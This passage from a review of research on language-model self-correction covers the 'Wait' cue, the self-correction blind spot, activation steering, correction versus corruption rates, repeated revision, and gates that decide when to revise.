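| Qwen3-32B | 0.045 | 0.793 | 0.894 (thinking mode) |
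| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.104 | 0.860 | 0.845 (thinking mode) |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 0.328 | 0.856 | 0.876 (thinking mode) |

The test measures only recovery from a supplied error, which is one part of solving a problem, so it does not show that "Wait" makes DeepSeek-V3 equivalent to DeepSeek-R1. The limit of 1,024 tokens also matters, since reasoning models often need far more. It affected even DeepSeek-V3, whose score on PRM800K-SC with the error in the user's message rose from 77.5% to 93.8% when Tsui allowed 4,096 tokens.

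### Planted errors and real ones

Every reply in this test contained an error, so the 89.3% does not measure how "Wait" affects correct replies. Even a model that abandoned its answer every time it saw the cue would not have abandoned a correct one.

The errors were also planted. Tsui collected mistakes that three models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them back to the models in the user's message. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Llama-3.1-8B, which had corrected 65.2% of the planted errors in GSM8K-SC, corrected 9.9% of its own errors in one collection of mathematics problems and 4.3% in another. Excluding olympiad-level problems from the first collection raised the model's rate only to 12.4%.

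The difference is not surprising, because GPT-4.1 planted mistakes in problems that most of these models can solve, whereas a model's own mistakes come from problems it got wrong. Tsui treats the 4.3–10.8% as a lower bound on the share of errors that a model had the knowledge to catch, and notes that the 64.5% describes the experiment and is not an estimate of how often models fail in use. The lower bound may be slightly too high, because a model that retries a problem will sometimes get it right by luck.

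In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, Theron (2026) tested a different cue on natural errors. Four non-reasoning models solved mathematics problems step by step. After each step, they stated their confidence in that step and in the solution still being on track. Theron kept problems that a model sometimes solved and sometimes failed, and used Claude Opus 5.5 to locate the first wrong step in each failed solution.

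At that step, the models' average confidence was still between 95.1% and 99.9%. Theron then replaced both confidence figures with either 10% or 95% and let the model continue. Models recovered more often after the low figure, by 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points depending on the model. So a cue in the reply can help with a model's real errors, at least on problems it is able to solve. But Theron, like Tyen and colleagues, had located the errors for the models. The models' stated confidence would almost never have revealed them. After a correct step, the same cue reduced the share of solved problems by up to 22.8 percentage points.

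### Few corrections in the training data

Tsui traces the blind spot to the examples that developers use to turn a base model into an assistant. People who write or rate them prefer polished answers, so the examples rarely include a mistake followed by a correction. To measure this, Tsui counted words such as "Wait", "But", "However" and "Hmm". The median example in five widely used instruction datasets contained none. In two datasets of reasoning written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170.

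These counts somewhat overstate the contrast, because the reasoning examples are much longer and "but" and "however" have many uses besides correcting a mistake. But *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that models mostly acquire "Wait" from training data and seldom develop it during reinforcement learning.

A fine-tuning experiment tests the explanation more directly. Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B for two passes over 5,306 short examples from one of the reasoning datasets, Mixture-of-Thoughts. The average blind spot fell by 76.0%:

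| | Right, error in the user's message | Right, error in the model's reply | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 79.7% → 67.8% | 13.6% → 61.9% | 0.829 → 0.088 |
| GSM8K-SC | 65.2% → 55.6% | 1.9% → 36.3% | 0.971 → 0.347 |
| PRM800K-SC | 18.1% → 29.5% | 2.0% → 23.2% | 0.889 → 0.212 |

Part of the reduction on the first two sets occurs because the model became worse at correcting errors in the user's message, but most of it is real improvement, as the middle column shows. More than 98% of the training examples were not about mathematics, yet the model improved on mathematical errors, so it seems to have learned a general habit of correcting itself rather than the knowledge needed for these problems.

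### A direction for whose turn it is

Tsui also looked for the blind spot inside two of the models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each layer of a transformer passes a long list of numbers, called an activation vector, on to the next. Tsui recorded this vector at the last token of each error, h, and averaged the difference between the two conditions over N examples:

d = (1/N) Σᵢ (hᵢ,internal − hᵢ,external)

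The wording of the error is identical in both conditions, so d should mainly reflect whose turn the text belongs to. Tsui calls it the conversational-role direction. (The two conditions also put the error at a different point in the conversation, which this design can't separate from the role.)

Tsui tested whether this direction affects the model's behavior by subtracting multiples of d at the thirteenth layer while the model was processing an error in its own reply. This pushed the activations toward what they would have been if the user had written the error. Subtracting three times d raised Llama's accuracy on GSM8K-SC from 1.9% to 25.8%. A random vector of the same length left it at 1.9%, and pushing the opposite way reduced it to zero. The direction computed on GSM8K-SC also worked on the other datasets, except for Qwen on SCLI5, where there was little room to improve.

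This is good evidence that the role affects whether the model corrects an error. It doesn't account for the whole gap, because Llama reached 65.2% when the user's message actually contained the error. Increasing the strength to five times d lowered Llama's accuracy on SCLI5 from 48.6% to 27.3%, and the model occasionally wrote the marker that opens an assistant's turn before correcting the error, as if the user had written the preceding text.

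"Wait" appears to work through a different mechanism. Tsui found that the word shifts the activations along d by the equivalent of subtracting 0.09 times d in Llama and 0.01 times d in Qwen, which is too little to explain the large improvement. Tsui suggests that the model learned in pre-training (the initial training on large amounts of text) that a re-evaluation tends to follow words like "Wait", but did not test the idea.

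An inserted "Wait" may also differ from one that a reasoning model writes unprompted. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (Troitskii, Pal and colleagues, 2025) identifies features in a model's activations just before the word that make it more or less likely. Some of these features also influence what the model does next, such as starting again or double-checking. When software inserts the word, the activations that normally precede it may be missing.

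### Does the word matter, or the role?

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, dispute the importance of "Wait". They planted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in an agent's own reasoning and told the agent to audit its work. In other versions, they also repeated the claim word for word in a user message, a tool's output or a "memory" block in the system prompt. They tested 12 combinations of model and task, with 30 problems in each.

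Qwen2.5-72B explicitly rejected the false claim in 16.7% of the arithmetic problems when it appeared only in the model's reasoning, and in 70.0% when the memory block repeated it. Repeating the claim inside the reasoning hardly helped. General warnings didn't help either. With the instruction "Intermediate arithmetic may be wrong", the model rejected the claim in none of the problems. Chen and colleagues argue that an outside message gives the model a distinct statement to respond to, which a general warning does not.

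Chen and colleagues also compared a user message containing only the claim with one that put "Wait," in front of it. The version with "Wait," did better in only two of the 12 combinations, and they conclude that the word is incidental. That conclusion doesn't extend to Tsui's experiment, where "Wait" came after the error within the model's own reply. Tsui also counted correct final answers, while Chen and colleagues counted replies that named the false claim and rejected it. Their agents often recalculated the right result without mentioning the false one, so moving the claim made no significant difference to the final answers.

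### Recovering without a cue

Non-reasoning models do sometimes correct an error in their own reply without any help. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, had seven models write the first 100 tokens of a solution. Another model, Llama 3.1 405B, then altered a number, an operator or a key phrase, and the first model carried on from the altered text. The table gives the share of right final answers:

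| Model | GSM8K, unaltered | GSM8K, altered | MATH-500, unaltered | MATH-500, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% | 59.0% | 18.0% |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7% | 9.3% | 45.4% | 14.4% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 12.1% | 57.8% | 25.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 75.0% | 52.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% | 85.1% | 54.0% |
| QwQ 32B Preview (reasoning model) | 95.2% | 66.4% | 85.5% | 61.6% |
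| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning model) | 96.4% | 89.3% | 91.9% | 90.0% |

In one problem, a worker's overtime pay was 1.2 times the normal rate, but the altered solution used 1.5. Llama 3.3 70B calculated with 1.5, then wrote "However", pointed out that the problem specified 1.2, and corrected the figure. Other non-reasoning models produced "Wait" and "Hold on" unprompted.

Silver and colleagues call this self-correction robust, while Tsui describes a blind spot, but they measured fairly similar recovery rates. Without a cue, Llama 3.3 70B recovered from 27.5% of the errors in Tsui's GSM8K-SC and Qwen2.5-72B from 58.0%. In Silver and colleagues' study, the rates were 43.1% and 41.8%. Small models mostly failed in both studies. Tsui and Silver and colleagues disagree mainly about whether a recovery rate of around 40% is high or low.

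Silver and colleagues acknowledge that some of these errors were probably easier to correct than natural ones. An altered figure can contradict the question, so the model only has to reread the question to catch the error. The services that ran the models also did not guarantee that prefill worked as described. If a service ignored the altered text and the model started from scratch, the result would have looked like a recovery.

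QwQ's recovery depended heavily on which model had written the beginning. On GSM8K, its recovery rate dropped from 66.4% to 24.0% when the altered text came from another model, apparently because QwQ was less likely to use its usual self-questioning style. DeepSeek-R1 was hardly affected.

A model can reach the right answer after a planted error by silently bypassing the error, without visibly correcting it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes these continuations from those that correct the error. Corrections occurred in 27% of the continuations.

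### Reflection before fine-tuning

If Tsui is right that "Wait" draws on something from pre-training, base models should respond to it too. In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), Essential AI tested 40 snapshots of OLMo-2 models taken during pre-training. The six sets of questions covered mathematics, code, logic and general knowledge, and each question came with misleading reasoning followed by "Wait,".

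In 231 of the 240 combinations of snapshot and question set, the model recovered from a planted error at least once. That is an easy standard to meet, since one of the sets had 9,070 examples. The rise in accuracy with more pre-training is more informative, with an average correlation of 0.76 between accuracy and the logarithm of compute. When the errors were the models' own, at least one recovery occurred in 154 of the 240 combinations. The trend was much weaker, with a correlation on GSM8K of 0.26, compared with 0.84 for planted errors. These questions were hard, because they included only ones that every snapshot of the same size had got wrong.

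Essential AI also compared "Wait," with no cue at all and with the sentence "Wait, I made a mistake". Accuracy with the plain cue closely followed a simple formula:

accuracy with "Wait," = e × A + (1 − e) × B

Here, e is how often the model openly questions the earlier reasoning after "Wait,", A is its accuracy after the sentence admitting a mistake, and B is the share of problems it gets right without a cue and without mentioning an error. With invented values of 0.4 for e, 0.6 for A and 0.1 for B, accuracy is 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.30.

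On this account, "Wait," sometimes leads the model to write that something is wrong, and the model then does about as well as if the text had already admitted a mistake. Otherwise the word has little effect. This fits Tsui's suggestion about pre-training. It also explains why tests with planted errors overstate how much the cue helps, since admitting a mistake helps only when there is one.

### A spectral theory of the blind spot

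*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (Petrova and Vejsiu, 2026) proposes a mathematical explanation. Let hₜ be the model's internal state at step t. The matrix Jₜ = ∂hₜ/∂hₜ₋₁ describes how a small change in one state affects the next, and the product of these matrices, F, describes how a small early change affects the final state. The spectral radius ρ is the largest absolute value among F's eigenvalues. If F is applied repeatedly, small changes die out when ρ is below 1 and can persist or grow when it is 1 or more.

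The theory's main claim is that a model has a blind spot exactly when ρ ≥ 1. Petrova and Vejsiu estimated ρ for four language models. For the two non-reasoning models, ρ was 1.31 and 1.22, and the blind spots were 64.2% and 61.5%. For the two reasoning models, ρ was 0.81 and 0.74, and the blind spots were 9.8% and 7.4%. These results fit the prediction, but the two pairs of models differ in their training, so many other measurements might separate them just as well. The proof also treats an external error as text and an internal one as a disturbance to the model's state, whereas Tsui inserted both as text.

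The part about "Wait" has more serious problems. According to the theory, a cue works if its relative effect on the internal state, κ, is greater than (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). Petrova and Vejsiu put κ at about 0.243 for "Wait" and compare it with the threshold at ρ = 0.95, which is 0.026. But at ρ = 0.95 the theory predicts no blind spot for the cue to remove. Where it does predict one, the threshold is zero or negative, and they call it vacuous. In their proof, they also first derive that κ must be below the threshold, then conclude that it must be above it. Finally, κ measures only the size of a shift, but in Tsui's experiment on Llama and GSM8K-SC, a random shift as large as the effective one did nothing.

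## Counting what a second pass repairs and what it breaks

Comparing accuracy before and after a second pass shows only the net change. If accuracy on 1,000 questions drops from 90% to 88%, the second pass may have broken 20 right answers and repaired none, or it may have broken 90 and repaired 70. The obvious remedy is to drop the second pass if it repaired none, but if it repaired 70, it would be worth looking for a way to keep those repairs. To tell the cases apart, a researcher has to compare the first and second answers to each question.

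### Four outcomes and a break-even point

Every question falls into one of four groups:

| | Right after revision | Wrong after revision |
|---|---|---|
| **Right at first** | Kept | Broken |
| **Wrong at first** | Repaired | Still wrong |

Let p be the accuracy of the first answers on N questions. The correction rate c is the share of wrong first answers that the second pass repairs, and the corruption rate γ is the share of right ones that it breaks. The second pass therefore repairs (1 − p)N × c answers and breaks pN × γ. Subtracting and dividing by N gives

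change in accuracy = (1 − p)c − pγ

This is bookkeeping and holds exactly for any set of questions. The second pass raises accuracy if the first term is larger, which means that

c > γ × p / (1 − p)

The multiplier p/(1 − p) is the number of right answers for every wrong one. Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption* that it rises steeply, from 3 when p is 0.75 to 19 when p is 0.95. At 95% accuracy, even a correction rate of 100% cannot make up for a corruption rate above 1/19, or about 5.3%, because there are so few errors to repair.

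Reitich applies the same arithmetic to one of the losses that Huang and colleagues reported, in which GPT-4 fell from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183 after one review. The review must have broken eight more answers than it repaired. Only nine answers were wrong at first, so it repaired between zero and nine and broke between eight and 17. The published totals are therefore compatible with any correction rate from 0% to 100%. With oracle labels, GPT-4 rose from 191 to 195, and because that procedure never revises a right answer, it must have repaired four and broken none.

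Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, estimated both rates for 11 models. They call 1 − γ the "confidence level" and c the "critique score". Their second pass simply asked the question again. The table gives five of their results on the GSM8K word problems, and the last column applies the break-even formula to them:

| Model | First answer | Second answer | Corruption rate | Correction rate | Correction rate needed to break even |
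|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM4-9B | 64.9% | 63.7% | 12.1% | 19.0% | 22.4% |
| Llama3-8B | 71.0% | 78.1% | 8.3% | 44.9% | 20.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.3% | 84.0% | 4.4% | 33.8% | 19.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.6% | 92.1% | 3.2% | 23.9% | 46.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95.7% | 95.9% | 0.1% | 7.5% | 2.2% |

GPT-4 Turbo broke a smaller share of its right answers than Llama3-8B did, yet it lost accuracy while Llama3-8B gained seven points. Qwen2.5-72B repaired very few of its errors but still gained slightly because it almost never broke a right answer. GLM4-9B started with low accuracy and still lost some, so a low starting point doesn't guarantee a gain.

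The two rates don't show why a model kept or changed its answer. Yang and colleagues note that a wrong answer can stay wrong because the model sticks to it or because the question is too hard for the model, and the correction rate doesn't distinguish between these cases.

### A 25-point gain from a low starting point

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, counted the four outcomes for a large set of open-weight models. The biggest gain in the detailed counts belongs to Llama-3.1-8B on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K. Of these, 186 answers stayed right, 44 went from right to wrong, 381 went from wrong to right, and 708 stayed wrong. This gives

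- p = (186 + 44) / 1,319 = 17.4%
- c = 381 / (381 + 708) = 35.0%
- γ = 44 / (186 + 44) = 19.1%

and a final accuracy of (186 + 381) / 1,319 = 43.0%. The gain of 25.5 points came with a high corruption rate, which did little damage only because the model had so few right answers to lose. If a model with 90% accuracy had the same two rates, it would gain 0.1 × 35.0 = 3.5 points and lose 0.9 × 19.1 = 17.2, for a net loss of about 14.

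Another of Zhang's results is close to this case. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, Llama-3.1-70B also repaired 35.0% of its errors and broke only 5.4% of its right answers. But 89.3% of its first answers were right, so it repaired 122 answers and broke 159.

The 14-point loss is only an illustration, because the rates would probably change with the starting accuracy. When a model gets 90% right, its remaining errors are mostly on difficult questions. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2025) reports that weaker models corrected a larger share of their errors than stronger ones did.

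The starting accuracy of 17.4% is suspiciously low. Wu and Yao measured 84.2% for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K with plain chain of thought, and Sun and colleagues measured 72.5% without any template. Zhang gives no reason for the low score. Other general-purpose models also started low, with Llama-3.1-70B at 35.5% and Qwen2.5-72B at 40.9%, while Phi-4-reasoning, a reasoning model, started at 95.5%. This pattern suggests the first prompt gave the general-purpose models little room to write out their working. In one GSM8K run of OLMo-3-7B whose records Zhang recovered, the software cut replies off at 256 tokens and did not use the model's chat format.

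The correction rate also indicates that the second prompt was better at getting this model to solve word problems. With it, the model solved 35% of the problems it had missed with the first prompt. That is twice the first prompt's success rate on the whole test, even though the missed problems should have been harder. Most of the 25-point gain therefore probably came from making up for a weak first prompt, a fault Huang and colleagues had found in earlier studies. Even after the gain, two calls reached only about half the accuracy that Wu and Yao got from one call.

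### Twenty-nine models on three tests

The full study covers 29 models and three tests. In the third test, Corr2Cause, the model judges whether a set of statements about correlations supports a causal claim. A few combinations of model and test are missing, which leaves 82 settings. Always accepting the revised answer lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 settings on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause.

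Accuracy changed by less than two points in most settings on the first two tests, including 22 on BoolQ and 21 on GSM8K. But every larger change on BoolQ was a loss.

Some of the largest swings probably have little to do with reconsidering an answer. Devstral-2-123B fell from 91.4% to 30.5% on BoolQ, far below what guessing would score on yes-or-no questions. Many of its second replies likely lacked an answer in the required form, which Zhang's scoring counts as wrong.

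On Corr2Cause, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both scored exactly 84.77% before and after revision. The simplest explanation is that each gave the same answer to every question and that this answer is right 84.77% of the time. If so, their stability doesn't reflect judgment. The largest gain on this test would also be less impressive, because Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B rose from 56.1% to 83.7%, which is still slightly less than a model would score by always giving that same answer.

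### Revising again and again

The same bookkeeping predicts what happens when a model revises repeatedly, provided that c and γ stay constant. Let pₜ be the accuracy after t rounds. The right answers after the next round are the ones the model keeps plus the ones it repairs:

pₜ₊₁ = (1 − γ)pₜ + c(1 − pₜ) = c + (1 − c − γ)pₜ

Accuracy stops changing when repairs and breakages cancel out, so that (1 − p\*)c = p\*γ. Solving for p\* gives

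p\* = c / (c + γ)

Subtracting p\* from both sides of the first equation shows that each round multiplies the distance from p\* by 1 − c − γ. Therefore

pₜ = p\* + (1 − c − γ)ᵗ (p₀ − p\*)

With Llama-3.1-8B's rates, p\* is 0.350 / (0.350 + 0.191), or about 65%, and the gap between accuracy and p\* shrinks by a little more than half each round. Starting from 17.4%, accuracy would rise to 43.0%, 54.7% and 60.1%. Starting from 90%, it would fall to 76.3% and then 70.0%, toward the same limit. Another round therefore raises accuracy if it is below p\* and lowers it if it is above.

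Answers can keep changing while accuracy stays the same. At 65% accuracy, each round would repair about 12% of all answers and break another 12%. This fits the switching back and forth that Zhang and colleagues saw when they asked GPT-3.5-turbo ten times whether it was sure.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived this formula and compared it with five rounds of real revision. They estimated the two rates from a single round, and the predicted curves closely matched the measured ones. For Llama3-8B, both rates stayed nearly constant from round to round. They also set the starting accuracy at values from 0% to 100% by supplying right or wrong first answers, and the model reached the same final accuracy each time.

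p\* is an upper bound, as they call it, only for a model that starts below it. In their test of the prompt "Are you sure?" on GSM8K, Llama3-8B started above p\* and declined toward it. The formula also explains why tests with oracle labels looked so good. If the loop never revises a right answer, γ is zero and p\* is 100% for any correction rate above zero.

Accuracy cannot pass the limit, but the rates they measured earlier for Llama3-8B on GSM8K imply a limit of 84%, well above the model's first-answer accuracy of 71%. Better prompts could also raise the limit. They conclude from the limit that the theory "almost announces the death of intrinsic self-correction", which is too strong. The formula does show that each extra round improves accuracy less than the one before, and each requires another call.

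Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, describe the same process with a two-state Markov model, in which an answer is either correct or incorrect and its next state depends only on its current one. They independently arrived at the same break-even condition and recommend continuing to revise only while it holds. They tested this on seven models with two mathematics sets and StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer. Four models, including GPT-5, lost accuracy, while o4-mini stayed level, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6 points and o3-mini gained 3.4.

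All three had corruption rates below 0.5%, which Liu and Meng treat as a sharp boundary between helpful and harmful revision. That boundary may hold for strong models that already get most questions right, but the equation has no universal threshold. Llama3-8B, for example, gained seven points on GSM8K with a corruption rate of 8.3%.

### When constant rates fail

The assumption of constant rates can fail even if the model behaves identically in every round, because some wrong answers are easier to repair than others. Suppose a model has 100 wrong answers. For 50 of them, each new pass has a 70% chance of correcting the answer, and for the other 50 it has no chance. The first round repairs 35 answers, so c is 35%. Of the 65 that remain, only 15 are repairable. The next round repairs 10 or 11 of these, so c drops to about 16%, and a prediction based on the first round would overestimate the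 repairs.

Reitich found that mixing different kinds of problems can seriously distort predictions of final accuracy. In the experiment, Mistral answered a problem, answered again after reading a worked solution by Llama 3.2, and passed the result to Qwen 2.5 to verify and fix. Reitich estimated the rates for each step on two batches of problems and used them to predict the final accuracy on a third. With a single pair of rates per step, the prediction was off by 12.1 points for pairs of linear equations and by 10.7 points for the most deeply nested arithmetic. Using separate rates for each kind of problem reduced these errors to 1.7 and 6.2 points.

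The rates can also change as the prompt grows. Yang and colleagues gave the model only its latest answer, so the prompt had the same form in every round. A template that keeps the whole history makes the prompt longer each round, and Wu and Yao saw the accuracy of ordinary self-correction collapse as that history accumulated.

### How wording moves both rates

A prompt that makes a model readier to change its answers usually raises both rates. Yang and colleagues tested this with three second-pass prompts on Llama3-8B. One asked the question again, one encouraged confidence in the first answer, and one told the model to look for errors. The first two columns below are averages over GSM8K, BoolQ and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. The last three columns combine the rates on each test with the model's first-answer accuracy. (For the third prompt on MMLU, this uses a correction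 rate of 36.0%. The paper prints 26.0%, but its own average requires 36.0%.)

| Second-pass prompt | Corruption rate | Correction rate | Change, GSM8K | Change, MMLU | Change, BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask again | 9.1% | 29.3% | +7.1 | +1.8 | +2.5 |
| Encourage confidence | 3.8% | 14.6% | +4.9 | +0.1 | +0.9 |
| Look for errors | 32.2% | 48.7% | −1.9 | −4.4 | −4.8 |

Asking the model to look for errors produced the most repairs but the worst results, because it more than tripled the corruption rate. Encouraging confidence prevented breakages but also prevented half of the repairs. Just asking again did best on all three tests, and Liu and colleagues also found that neutral wording worked best.

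With the error-hunting prompt on BoolQ, the second answer was right 54.6% of the time when the first was right, and 62.3% of the time when the first was wrong. The theory of repeated revision assumes that a right second answer is never more likely after a wrong first answer than after a right one.

Adding examples of revision to the prompt led to the same trade-off. More examples of keeping a right answer lowered both rates, and more examples of fixing a wrong one raised both. Yang and colleagues avoided the trade-off only by fine-tuning. After they trained Llama2-7B on both kinds of example, revision raised its BoolQ accuracy from 62.4% to 74.0%. After ordinary fine-tuning on right answers, revision barely changed accuracy, from 63.6% to 63.8%.

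Zhang ran a similar comparison with 11 models on BoolQ, keeping their first answers fixed and varying only the instruction. The neutral version told the model to double-check and change its answer only if the passage clearly contradicted it. Two others encouraged the model to keep its answer, one more strongly, and two encouraged it to switch. All five lowered average accuracy, the neutral version least. The more forceful instructions to switch added more breakages than repairs. Zhang gives no margins of error for these averages, so small differences between the prompts may be noise.

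An instruction can also stop revision altogether. For arithmetic, Zhang used a prompt that begins "Act as a verifier, not a fresh solver" and tells the model to keep its answer unless it finds a concrete contradiction. The model had to reply with KEEP or CHANGE and a final answer. With OLMo-3-7B on GSM8K, all 533 right answers stayed right and all 768 wrong ones stayed wrong. The model explicitly chose KEEP 869 times, and the software applied KEEP by default in the other 432 cases. An accuracy table would show that the second pass did no harm, but not that it kept every answer.

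How the software reads the second reply can matter as much as the instruction. OLMo-3.1-32B scored 48.6% on GSM8K under the keep-or-change rule, but only 26.8% when Zhang graded the answer in the second reply directly.

Liu and Meng had more success with an instruction to verify first. It reduced GPT-4o-mini's corruption rate from 2% to zero and turned a loss of 6.2 points into a gain of 0.2. A 2% rate cannot cause a loss that large in one round, so the loss must have built up over several. The prompt made almost no difference to models that already broke few answers. Preventing breakages removed the harm but produced hardly any improvement. Liu and Meng suspect that a higher correction rate requires training.

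Extra material in the prompt can raise the corruption rate too. Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 of its own short Python programs, all of which had passed their tests. The model broke 28 of them (7.8%). When the prompt also included material from Mistral about the task, it broke 100 (28.0%). Every program worked at the start, so the experiment can't show whether the material would have helped with faulty ones.

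### Deciding in advance whether to revise

If a second pass both repairs and breaks answers, a system could try to run it only where a repair is likely. Zhang tested this with a gate, a small classifier that uses features of the first answer to determine whether to run the second pass. These features include the probability the model assigned to its answer and whether the reply had the right format. Zhang trained the gates on questions with known answers, but the correct answer is not one of a gate's inputs. Because the gate runs before the second pass, skipping a revision also saves the computation needed to generate it. A system that generates both answers and then picks one always has to run both passes.

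A gate is useful only if it beats both simple alternatives, which are to keep every first answer and to accept every revision:

| Model and test | Keep all | Revise all | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, BoolQ | 80.8% | 72.3% | 86.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 43.0% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, Corr2Cause | 56.1% | 83.7% | 56.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, Corr2Cause | 81.7% | 40.4% | 80.5% |

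The gate succeeded most clearly with Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ. Revising every answer lowered the score by more than eight points, but the gate let through 276 repairs and only 106 breakages, for a gain of about five points. For Llama-3.1-8B, nearly all of the improvement came from revision, and the gate added just 0.6 points. With Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, the gate failed completely, and a gain of nearly 28 points was lost. In the last row, the gate prevented a large loss, but keeping every first answer would have been simpler and scored slightly higher.

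The BoolQ success was also unusually large. The median gain over keeping every first answer was 0.5 points across all BoolQ runs, compared with 0.1 on GSM8K and 0.3 on Corr2Cause. The gates beat both alternatives in 19 of 25 runs on BoolQ, but in only five of 28 on GSM8K and five of 25 on Corr2Cause.

Zhang calls the gating results exploratory. With the surviving records, Zhang could check the first and second answers question by question in only two of the 82 settings, both on GSM8K. For many gates, Zhang could not confirm that the test questions were separate from those used to tune the gate. If the two sets overlapped, the reported accuracies are too high. Zhang also did not test whether a gate trained on one task works on another, so a user would need labeled questions for each new task.

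Letting the model decide when to revise avoids the need for labels, but the results have been poor. Samanta and colleagues sampled nine responses in each round and tried three rules, under which revision continued if the model judged any, most or all of the responses to be wrong. Over several rounds, self-correction still usually broke more answers than it fixed. Liu and Meng report that an adaptive form of self-consistency stopped harmful revision, but having the model state its confidence lowered accuracy by 3.8 points.

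A much simpler approach is to measure c and γ on a sample of labeled questions, then decide once for a whole group of questions whether to use the second pass. Reitich tested this on arithmetic problems that Llama 3.2 answered again after reading Mistral's worked solutions. The rates from two batches predicted a loss at every level of difficulty in the third batch, so the rule never used the second pass. Accuracy stayed at 84.9%, but always using the second pass would have lowered it to 64.9%.

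## Which tasks and models gain from a second pass

It would help to predict, without labeled questions, which tasks gain from revision. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on logic problems, reasoning questions and word games. The second pass helped most when the question listed the conditions a right answer must meet.

### Checking an answer against listed conditions

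In a satisfiability problem, the model must set variables to true or false so that every clause in a list is true. Suppose the clauses are "x₁ or x₂", "not x₁ or x₃" and "not x₂ or not x₃". If only x₁ is true, the second clause fails. Setting x₃ to true as well fixes it without breaking the others. One of the test problems had 40 clauses and 19 variables, which can be set in 524,288 ways, but checking one of those ways only requires reading through the clauses.

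Here the question lists everything to check, so a single instruction to go through the clauses one by one is a complete check for every problem of this type, whereas with the bat-and-ball puzzle the prompt's author has to work out what to check.

Stav and colleagues used two calls for satisfiability and the word games (answer, then review and revise) and three for the reasoning questions (answer, critique, new answer). The reasoning questions came from BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a set of 23 difficult tasks, and from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level academic questions. All models ran at temperature zero. The table gives accuracy before and after the second pass:

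| Model | Satisfiability | BBEH, free answer | BBEH, multiple choice | Humanity's Last Exam, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% → 65.0% | 17.0% → 25.7% | 27.8% → 26.5% | 9.5% → 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% → 93.6% | 28.8% → 31.9% | 35.0% → 34.5% | 11.0% → 13.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% → 92.7% | 35.3% → 47.0% | 39.0% → 42.8% | 13.5% → 20.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% → 82.9% | 38.2% → 43.4% | 42.0% → 47.8% | 16.5% → 23.5% |
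| Gemini Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 80.9% → 82.3% | 84.0% → 85.1% | 34.2% → 35.4% |

Mistral Large is a non-reasoning model. Gemini Pro (Gemini 3 Pro in the first three columns, Gemini 2.5 Pro in the last) is a reasoning model. The other three can run with or without thinking. Stav and colleagues don't report which mode they used, although the name "DeepSeek-Chat" suggests that model ran without thinking.

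On satisfiability, the second pass corrected about half of Mistral Large's wrong answers and more than half of every other model's. It turned 6% of Mistral Large's right answers into wrong ones, compared with fewer than 1% of the other models'. On the multiple-choice BBEH questions, it turned 35% of Mistral Large's right answers and 38% of Haiku's into wrong ones, which canceled out the corrections.

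On Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku first answered 22 of 200 questions correctly. The second pass broke 17 of those answers and fixed 22 wrong ones, for a net gain of 2.5 points. Because so few of the original right answers stayed right, this looks more like guessing again than correcting mistakes. Stav and colleagues report the broken answers as 8.5%, which makes the damage look small because it is a share of all 200 questions rather than of the 22 Haiku had right.

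Multiple-choice questions may also limit how much a model revises. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same kind of test. On the multiple-choice version, accuracy rose only slightly from round to round, and the models changed very few of their answers to questions about ambiguous pronouns.

### Other explanations for the gains

The first and final BBEH prompts differed in more than the request to review. The first prompt called the model a "precise short-answer engine" or instructed it to answer with one letter, while the final prompt said "You may think step by step". Stav and colleagues checked that the later prompts contained no new information about the task, but a non-reasoning model can gain a great deal just from having room to write out its working, so some of the BBEH gains probably come from a weak first prompt.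 This is less of a concern for the satisfiability results, because the first prompt there already asked the model to analyze the formula.

To find out what the tasks with large gains had in common, Stav and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 score each BBEH task from 1 to 100 on how easy its answers are to verify and how much reasoning it requires. The rank correlation between score and average gain (1 if both put the tasks in the same order, 0 if the two orders are unrelated) was 0.65 for verifiability and 0.54 for reasoning intensity. Movie recommendation scored low on both and lost 4.3 points.

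But the fit is loose. Zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from clues who lives in which house, gained the most (16.2 points) despite a verifiability score of only 36. Matching brackets had the highest verifiability score, 83, and gained 3.1 points. Gains correlated significantly with verifiability in three of the five models and with reasoning in two. The prompts could also explain the 0.54, since demanding a short answer does the most harm on tasks that need a lot of working.

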